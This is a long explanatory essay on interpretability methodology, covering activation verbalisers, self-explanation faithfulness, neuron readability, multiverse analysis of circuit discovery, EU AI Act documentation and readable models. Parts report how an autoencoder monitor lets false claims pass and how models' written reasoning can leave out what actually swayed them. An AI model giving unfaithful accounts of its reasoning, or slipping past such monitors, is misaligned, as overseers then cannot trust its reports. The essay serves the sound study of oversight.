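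In verbalisation, a second model, the verbaliser, receives the target model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. If it reports that the activations represent a city in France, the answer could have come from the target's own processing, the input text (which the activations largely preserve), or the verbaliser's general knowledge. We learn something about the target that we couldn't have learned by reading the prompt only if the answer came from the target's own processing.

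In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations from one word into a model that is completing a prompt, while LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations from a whole text. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, but no activations.

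| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Access to the activations brought no overall advantage. Earlier researchers had used results on these questions as evidence that verbalisers work. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This method matched LIT on most of the six tasks, so a verbaliser could in principle do well just by recovering the prompt.

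For a harder test, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies, which the verbaliser had never seen. When the attributes fitted the stereotype the name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, that fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, because it was guessing from the names. When both the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

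A zero could mean that the verbaliser did not use what was in the activations, or that the facts were hard to find there. The second possibility deserves some weight because, in a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was only 18 to 38% accurate.

The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful verbaliser should then score zero, but LIT scored between 12 and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50%. Lucky guesses may explain the low end of these ranges but are unlikely to explain the high end. The verbaliser seems to have picked up the name from the target's activations and supplied the facts from its own training.

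### A false detail costs almost nothing

The natural language autoencoders that turned a carrot couplet into a paragraph about a rabbit have a safeguard that older verbalisers lack. A second model has to rebuild the activations from the paragraph. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well this safeguard works in one released pair of models, by rebuilding activations from two competing paragraphs and checking which came closer to the real ones.

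The correct paragraph won all 320 comparisons against paragraphs describing activations from a different conversation, so the paragraphs clearly depend on the activations. But it won only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

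Denamganaï attributes the false claims to training, which rewards a paragraph for leading back to its own activations but not for ruling out similar ones. A paragraph can therefore mention a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt and lose little reward. It seems unlikely that the two models instead developed a private code that only looks like English, because the reconstruction got only slightly worse when an unrelated model paraphrased the text. The false claims in this experiment were about things anyone could check against the conversation, not about what the model intends, which is what people most want to learn from the method.

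### A model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can write a good reason for an answer from the question alone, as a stranger could, so it may not be in the best position to explain itself. Li and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, among work showing that such explanations can be unreliable. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, for example, an expert's endorsement swayed the models, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert.

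*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) applies the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to these accounts. A faithful account can reveal the faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer, but a plausible one can hide it.

A model's explanations of its own answers raise people's confidence more reliably than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, by now an old model, would answer follow-up questions. With its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

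A simple control for this, which Li and colleagues used on verbalisers, is to give the question and the answer to a different model and ask it for an explanation. If people predict the first model at least as well from that explanation as from the first model's own, the test provides no evidence that the self-explanation reflects special access to the model's reasoning.

### Do fluent explanations hide errors?

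*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. When people found a model's reasoning unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got more mixed results from three experiments. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, followed by an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

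In the second experiment, 100 students worked on similar puzzles with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten. Those who saw a language model's explanations overrode a wrong answer with the right one in 16.2% of cases, while those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option did so in 37.5%. The difference across the four kinds of AI support wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.055$), so the result doesn't prove that fluent explanations mask errors. The groups also saw predictions from different models, whose wrong answers may not have been equally easy to catch. With 20 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a large effect either.

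In the third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the explanations helped. The 20 students who saw them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5%. Both differences are the opposite of what we would expect if explanations masked the AI's errors. The overall comparison among groups was highly statistically significant.

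Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. That seems plausible, because a student can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, and a bad argument reveals the error. But the model and the quality of the explanations changed along with the task. An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help in this way. Its reasoning about the question can be sound and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

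### Five controls

| Control | What the analyst does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Hides from the labeller the hypothesis and which samples are decoys | Labels that follow the labeller's hopes |
| No-access baseline | Gives a second explainer the text but no activations | Descriptions written from the prompt or general knowledge |
| Swapped activations | Keeps the question and substitutes activations from another input | Descriptions that don't depend on the activations |
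| Held-out scoring | Uses the label to predict activity on new texts | Labels that fit only the examples that suggested them |
| Independent explainers | Has others label the same part by other means | Labels peculiar to one explainer |

The case for blinding is indirect. Krishna and colleagues' participants often chose between conflicting explanations by intuition, which is less likely to favour the hoped-for result if the labeller doesn't know what that result is. When the labeller is a language model, the analyst can keep the hypothesis out of the prompt but can't remove what the model learned in training. The no-access baseline therefore matters much more for models, and Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence for this.

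Swapping activations is the minimum test. Denamganaï's pair passed a test of this kind perfectly but barely responded to a false detail. An analyst should therefore also compare the description with alternatives that each differ from it in a single claim.

Held-out scoring needs the same care. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage, with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the labels "Colorado" and "American states" would both do well against random text, and only passages about other states, such as Utah or Kansas, would separate them. In a harder test, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activity word by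 word. Replacing the ablated neuron's activity with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the ablation, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

Agreement between explainers supports an explanation only to the extent that the explainers are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text will tend to make the same guess from the same examples, so their agreement adds little evidence.

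### Are most neurons already readable?

This bears on a dispute that began in October 2026. Cammarata argues against the view, long held by many researchers, that neurons are hopelessly polysemantic, meaning that each one has several unrelated functions. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

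Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how much this matters, though his view has circulated mainly in paraphrase. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that he finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had already turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical safety problems directly, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes.

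The dispute is partly about what counts as one job. Cammarata writes that the share depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'", and he doesn't want anyone to put too much weight on the number. The neuron for "John" has two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, counted by output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their result, reached with a different method, does lend support, but to a narrower claim than Cammarata's.

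Cammarata's main explanation for neurons that still look mixed is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron branches out from one meaning to neighbouring ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. An explainer could stretch this idea to cover anything, because a patient person can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. When a neuron seems to have an unrelated job, Cammarata looks more closely and nearly always finds a connection. He may well be right each time, but rechecking only the neurons that don't seem to fit, like the hospital analyst's one-sided rechecking, will reduce the number of exceptions whether or not the connections are real.

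How many neurons seem to matter also depends on how one counts them. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of their model, and its loss, the measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Explainers can therefore support the view they prefer by quoting the share to make networks look simple or the number to make them look complex.

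A blinded experiment could settle the factual part. Both sides would first agree on what "one job" means and how weak an activation can be and still count. Labellers would then receive sets of texts, without knowing that some came from real neurons, some from random directions in the same layer, and some from two unrelated neurons mixed together. If they found one main job in 90% of the real neurons, Cammarata's claim would be well supported if they did so for only 20% of the decoys, but at 80% the result would mostly reflect their skill at finding patterns. Recursive generalisation needs a separate test, in which labellers predict from a neuron's early meaning which later ones it will acquire, then check their predictions against saved copies of the model from later in training.

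Nanda could accept a good result on both and still be unimpressed, since knowing what each neuron does falls short of knowing how billions of activations combine into a decision. Answering his objection requires a test of usefulness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. They also report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. To change Nanda's overall view, neurons would probably have to do something on such tasks that existing tools can't.

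## Fixing the analysis in advance and repeating it under other settings

A blinded labeller can't favour the hoped-for result, but the analyst can still choose the settings that produce it. Two safeguards from other sciences limit that choice. In pre-registration, the analyst writes down the question, method, settings and rule for success before running the analysis, and deposits the plan somewhere that records the date. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every specification (a full set of analytic choices) that a competent colleague could defend, and reports how the conclusion varies across them.

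A dated plan and a multiverse analysis prevent different problems. The analyst who rescued a failed prediction did so by replacing certain heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, which turned a 10% drop into a 60% drop. If a dated plan had specified averages, readers could have seen the switch. If it had specified zeros, the analyst could have honestly reported 60%, and nobody would have learned about the 10%. A multiverse analysis would include both figures, but without a plan, the analyst could afterwards drop the specifications that gave unwelcome results and call them indefensible.

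Analysis settings can change the result even when everyone acts in good faith. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which several research groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. Psychologists adopted pre-registration after questionable research practices had produced false positives across their field.

### Would two analysts file the same account?

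Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined the two safeguards. The question was whether two competent analysts, given the same model and the same software, would file the same account of it with a regulator. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was completing sentences like "John gave a drink to". Software for circuit discovery scores the model's 32,491 connections and keeps the important ones, but the analyst has to make seven choices:

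| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score a connection's importance | 7 |
| What to put in place of an ablated activation | 7 |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement | 4, for five of the seven replacements |
| How to measure whether the circuit works | 4 |
| Where to set the threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random seed picks the test sentences | 5 |

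Every option came from a published implementation. The second and third choices give $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations, so the full grid has $7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, and Mahale didn't repair it because the software was part of what the study was testing. That left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

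A short program then turned each circuit into one of nine possible statements for the regulator. Each statement gave the circuit's main location in the network (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Before the main run, Mahale fixed this program, the grid and the thresholds for success, and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

The main measure is the flip rate, which is how often two specifications picked at random would disagree:

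$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

$N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. Suppose 6 of 10 specifications give "early" and 4 give "late". There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to draw one specification and then another. The two agree in $6 \times 5 + 4 \times 3 = 42$ of them, so $F = 1 - 42/90$, or about 0.53. Two analysts who picked their settings at random would disagree slightly more than half the time, even though 60% of the specifications give "early".

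For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. If $\pi^*$ is the share of the commonest statement and $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate, then the evidence passes when

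$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, the loosest in the plan, the most common statement must appear in at least 80% of the specifications. The small example fails because its most common statement appears in 60%, and GPT-2's circuits fail with 41.1%.

The rule requires the provider to list the defensible settings with a citation for each, publish the program that turns results into statements, and report how often the statements agree. A regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. If every specification shares a fault, the statements can all agree and still be false. The share that agree isn't a probability either, because adding more settings of the kind that favours "early" would raise the share for "early" without any new evidence about the network.

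### What moves the statement

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by fixing one of the seven choices. Mahale tested this by comparing only specifications that shared a setting:

| What the two specifications share | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Altered sentences | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
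| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Replacement for ablated activations | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, which the statement also leaves out | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the metric matters most, but analysts who fix it still disagree more often than not. Circuit size matters much more, but it is a result of the choices rather than one of them. Mahale attributes 78.8% of its variation to the combination of replacement and altered sentences. A standard that fixed those two together might therefore achieve much more than the table suggests, which shows only the effect of fixing each choice separately.

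The last figure, 27.1%, is the fairest single measure of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located, but it averages very different cases. About 45% of pairs differed when the circuits had 10 connections, and none differed when they had 10,000. Those two sizes supply 89% of the pairs in the average. For sizes from 20 to 2,000 connections, the rate ranged from 34% to 58%.

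Mahale also drew random sets of connections of the same sizes and put them through the same program. At the same size, the random sets had a flip rate of 0.42, against 0.27 for the discovered circuits, so circuit discovery does find something about the model. The discovered circuits' advantage comes from those with up to 200 connections. A random set of 1,000 connections touches all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs, so it always leads to the same statement and looks perfectly stable.

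The planned comparison did not allow for size and gave the opposite result, with random sets flipping less often than real circuits (67.7% against 73.2%). Pre-registration had committed Mahale to a misleading figure, and Mahale handled this properly by reporting it with the breakdown that explains it.

### How far to trust the 73%

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m and specified what would count as a failure to replicate, but hadn't run it when the paper came out.

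A bigger concern is that the thresholds removed specifications unevenly. They removed 52.3% overall, but 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (the harm done by removing the circuit) and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

This affects what the two most common statements mean. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement. It must have been "early and distributed", because the only other statement that common was "late and sparse", which can't describe nearly a third of the network. So about two-thirds of the "early and distributed" statements came from these very large circuits, while the "late and sparse" ones came from very small circuits. The two statements could both be true, since GPT-2 may be unable to do the task without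 a few late connections, and a circuit may need thousands of connections, many of them early, to do the task alone. Mahale, however, writes that the statements contradict each other, and a regulator who received both would certainly think so.

Some specifications are also less defensible than others. A third of the surviving circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name 51% of the time, which is about chance. An analyst could cite a paper to defend each setting that led to such a circuit, but nobody competent would accept the circuit as an explanation of how the model does the task. A multiverse analysis counts every combination of settings once, including those a sensible person would immediately discard. It would have been reasonable to add a rule to the plan that a circuit must perform the task.

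Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed had little effect on the flip rate, which stayed between 70% and 77%. Mahale also wrote a version for the people affected by a decision, based on which part of the input matters. Even its simplest form, which has only two possible statements, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

These statements all describe where a circuit is or which input it uses, but not what it does. Two analysts with different circuits could both submit Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the model discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. We can't tell from the study how often this would happen.

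Mahale replies to this kind of objection that the circuits also behave differently. Two circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on about 60% of the test sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because small circuits that guess will agree only by chance. Two large circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated, and they could still be using the same method on the sentences they get right.

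The 73.2% is a sound measure of how often analysts would disagree if they chose among published settings at random and never checked whether the result was any good. That scenario is rather artificial, and real analysts would probably disagree less often, but the rates at fixed sizes suggest that they would still disagree far too often for a regulator to rely on a single analyst.

### Settings that change the question

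Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that a circuit's score depends heavily on how one tests it. They list six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, what to replace the activations with, at which words to replace them, whether to destroy the right answer or restore it, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all six choices the same way. They also released the software that Mahale used.

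Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues used other reasonable settings and got some scores above 100%, meaning a stronger preference than the full model's, and some below 0%, meaning a preference for the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 2 on both. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives $2/2.5$, or 80%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which gives the lower score on their data too.

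Miller and colleagues argue that some of the settings test different things, so there need not be one correct setting. They demonstrate this with one of the compiled networks whose program is known, which computes the proportion of the input that is the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing that connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the connection does count. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with the first kind of replacement but compared the results with a reference circuit made with the second. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

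Similarly, researchers who replace activations in GPT-2 with zeros are studying how the model does the whole task, including how it predicts that a name should come next. If they use averages over similar sentences instead, they take that prediction for granted and study only how the model selects the name. An analyst who leaves the ablation method out of a filing therefore hasn't stated which question the analysis addresses. Some of Mahale's flips must come from pairs of specifications that addressed different questions, and a regulator could prevent those flips by stating the question.

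The choice of sentences causes trouble too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. The importance of a connection $e$ on one sentence $x$ is the change in the output when the connection carries its value from an altered sentence $x'$:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

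$M_e$ is the value that the connection carries and $Y$ is the measure of the model's answer. The analyst wants the average of $S$ over all sentences of this kind but has only a sample. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed $S$ exactly for every connection and sentence in their sample, and it varied widely from one sentence to the next. The fast approximations that most researchers use added more noise. In the last step, the analyst keeps or drops each connection, which can magnify small differences. If the cut-off is 0.100, a change from 0.101 to 0.099 removes a connection from the circuit.

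They measured the effect with a bootstrap, which means drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and rerunning the whole analysis. They did this 100 times, also varied the wording and the settings, and found unstable circuits under nearly every kind of change. Their experiments covered three tasks and included Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model, so the instability isn't limited to GPT-2 small.

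This result is compatible with Mahale's table, in which the seed that picks the test sentences hardly matters, because the two measure different things. A circuit can lose half its connections and still lie mostly in the late layers. And when six other choices vary freely, fixing the seed can't make the statements agree much more. An analyst with one fixed set of settings should still run the bootstrap, which takes little compute because it can reuse stored activations.

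### What to report

*The Dead Salmons* gives a checklist for anyone who publishes an explanation:

1. Target: state the behaviour and inputs under study, the questions that the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error.
2. Remaining error: report how wrong the chosen explanation still is.
3. Identifiability: say whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if it doesn't, report the whole set.
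4. Uncertainty: report how the result varies across seeds, datasets, saved copies of the model, interventions and analytic choices.
5. Null models: report what the same method finds in them.
6. Scope: say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain.

For the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", the author would include the scores under other ablation methods in the checklist's fourth item, and state in the sixth whether the circuit is meant to explain why the model outputs a name at all. The checklist doesn't cover when the author settled the analysis or how many runs came before that. An author should add both, because a reader can't interpret the other items without them.

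### What the EU AI Act asks for

Mahale's imagined filing is based on the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk. Many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services count as high-risk, and their providers must prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and an assessment of the technical measures that help the organisations using the system to interpret its outputs. The documentation must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

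Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people affected by a decision have a separate right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

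The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, postpones the documentation duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

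The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of August 2026 still stands, so formally people already have this right. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in August 2026.

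Mahale calls circuits and similar findings the obvious source of evidence for such filings, but the legal text doesn't require them. A provider could describe a system's general logic without any post-hoc interpretation, by explaining what the system was designed to do, what it was trained to optimise and how its components fit together. If a provider does file a circuit or a list of SHAP values, neither Annex IV nor Article 86 specifies how to choose among conflicting explanations or requires the provider to disclose the ones it left out.

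### When the evidence fits several explanations

More disclosure wouldn't always help, according to Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They are mainly concerned with what institutions infer about people, such as an employer who reads a low score from a hiring model as a sign of poor diligence. Let $o$ stand for everything anyone has observed, let $z$ stand for a hidden quality such as diligence, and let $q(z \mid o)$ be a theory of how the two are related. Each theory gives a complete account of the world:

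$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

Summing this expression over all values of $z$ gives $p(o)$, whichever theory we started with. All the theories therefore imply the same observations, so we can't use the observations to choose between them.

In one of their examples, a thousand reported cases in an epidemic could mean that doctors detected 10% of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000. Another year of case counts wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, but testing a random sample of the population would. Similarly, the employer can publish the hiring model's code and every parameter without showing that a low score means poor diligence. The model learned to predict how long people stay in a job, which also depends on working conditions and other offers.

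Mukundan and colleagues would therefore put the burden on the institution. It would write what they call a Validity Case, stating the exact claim it relies on, the evidence and assumptions that rule out the alternatives, and what it would do if the claim failed, such as withdrawing it or reconsidering past decisions. If the evidence leaves a range of possibilities, they would ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range.

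That last test would improve Mahale's rule. Disagreement between "early" and "late" layers doesn't matter to a job applicant if every defensible analysis shows that the model did not use her age. If a third of them show that it did, the employer can't rely on the majority. Unlike the employer, who can't remove an applicant's diligence to see what changes, analysts of networks can often get the missing evidence by intervening.

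### What pre-registration cannot stop

A dated plan shows that the plan existed on that date, but not that the analyst hadn't already run the analysis. That order is hard to fake in a clinical trial, because the patients haven't been treated when the plan is registered. A trained network can be analyzed before registration, and it gives the same output every time it gets the same input. An analyst can therefore try sixty specifications, register the best one, and then "confirm" it by running it again.

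Mahale looked at some results from six of the 1,540 discovery runs before locking the plan, and disclosed both this and the uneven discards those results revealed. Readers have to take such disclosures on trust. Fresh test sentences catch an explanation that fits only the old ones, but they offer little protection against trying settings in advance and keeping one that gives the desired answer, since that setting will probably give the same answer on the next set of similar sentences.

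Pre-registration has other gaps. An analyst can register several plans and publish the one that worked, or word a plan so loosely that it permits many analyses. A lender can also search equally accurate models for a convenient one and then register a faultless analysis of it, so a reviewer would still want an explanation histogram across other models.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can attach failed reproductions and negative or partial results to a paper at any time after publication. This would help with well-known models that many people study, but would do little for a bank's private model, which outsiders can't run.

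A multiverse analysis is a better defence against analysts who secretly try out the analysis beforehand, because an analyst who has to report all sixty specifications gains nothing by knowing which one looks best. But analysts who know the results can still find reasons to leave out specifications that contradict the result they want. The list should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen the results and doesn't care how they turn out, such as a standards body or an auditor with access to the model.

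## Choosing between explaining a trained network and building a model that limits its explanations

Running every defensible analysis of a network takes a lot of work, most of which an organisation can avoid by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that organisations should do this for all high-stakes decisions. Nobody can yet replace large language models with readable ones, so for them the choice is between explaining an ordinary network after training and training a different kind that is easier to explain.

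### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An imperfect explanation is sometimes wrong, and its readers can't tell when. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. For example, ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

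The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin's best-known counterexample predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules make both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) would contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

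A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

$$\frac{\text{people misclassified}}{\text{people in the data}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the list and prove that no other list scores better. Anyone with the data can therefore check that a vendor didn't pick a worse list for convenience, although the vendor still chooses $\lambda$ and the input features.

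Matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. She cites studies in which standard and readable methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, however the researchers defined it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalls that her first black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above what the black boxes had achieved.

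A 1% difference isn't always negligible. For a lender with a million applicants, it is 10,000 decisions. Much of this evidence also comes from projects Rudin worked on herself, but at least one outsider had found the same thing. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections.

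Rudin attributes the pattern to noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it perfectly. A complex model tends to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases, which pushes the analyst towards simpler models. The noise also makes many models hard to tell apart, so the Rashomon set is large. Simple functions can usually approximate complicated ones, so a large set is likely to include some simple models.

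The argument doesn't apply to tasks with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language. Her case is therefore strong for loan and bail decisions, but it gives no reason to expect that a readable model could replace a language model.

Readable models have other drawbacks. Finding a good one can be a hard computational problem, and it takes people who know both the methods and the subject. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that most companies lack those people and use ready-made networks instead. Vendors also can't easily charge for a model made of three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal is to require anyone who introduces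 a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. That would be a small addition to the EU's technical documentation, and it would force providers to try readable models.

### Choosing among readable models

A readable model is its own explanation, but someone still has to choose the model. The weighted sums that gave one height column all the credit, or none, were readable. A vendor of risk scores might similarly find two equally accurate lists of rules, one based on age and the other on earlier arrests, and sell the one that suits its customers. If it sold the second, it could truthfully say that its model ignores age, but that wouldn't show that age has nothing to do with reoffending.

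The statistician Leo Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect in 2001, used it as an argument against simple statistical models. He wrote that two statisticians could each find a simple model that fitted the data, and that the two models would give "different pictures of nature's mechanism".

The readable list is still a great improvement for the defendant, because its rules are the ones that decide her case and she can check whether the clerk entered her age correctly. X-hacking with readable models can mislead people about the world, even though the rules accurately show how the model decides.

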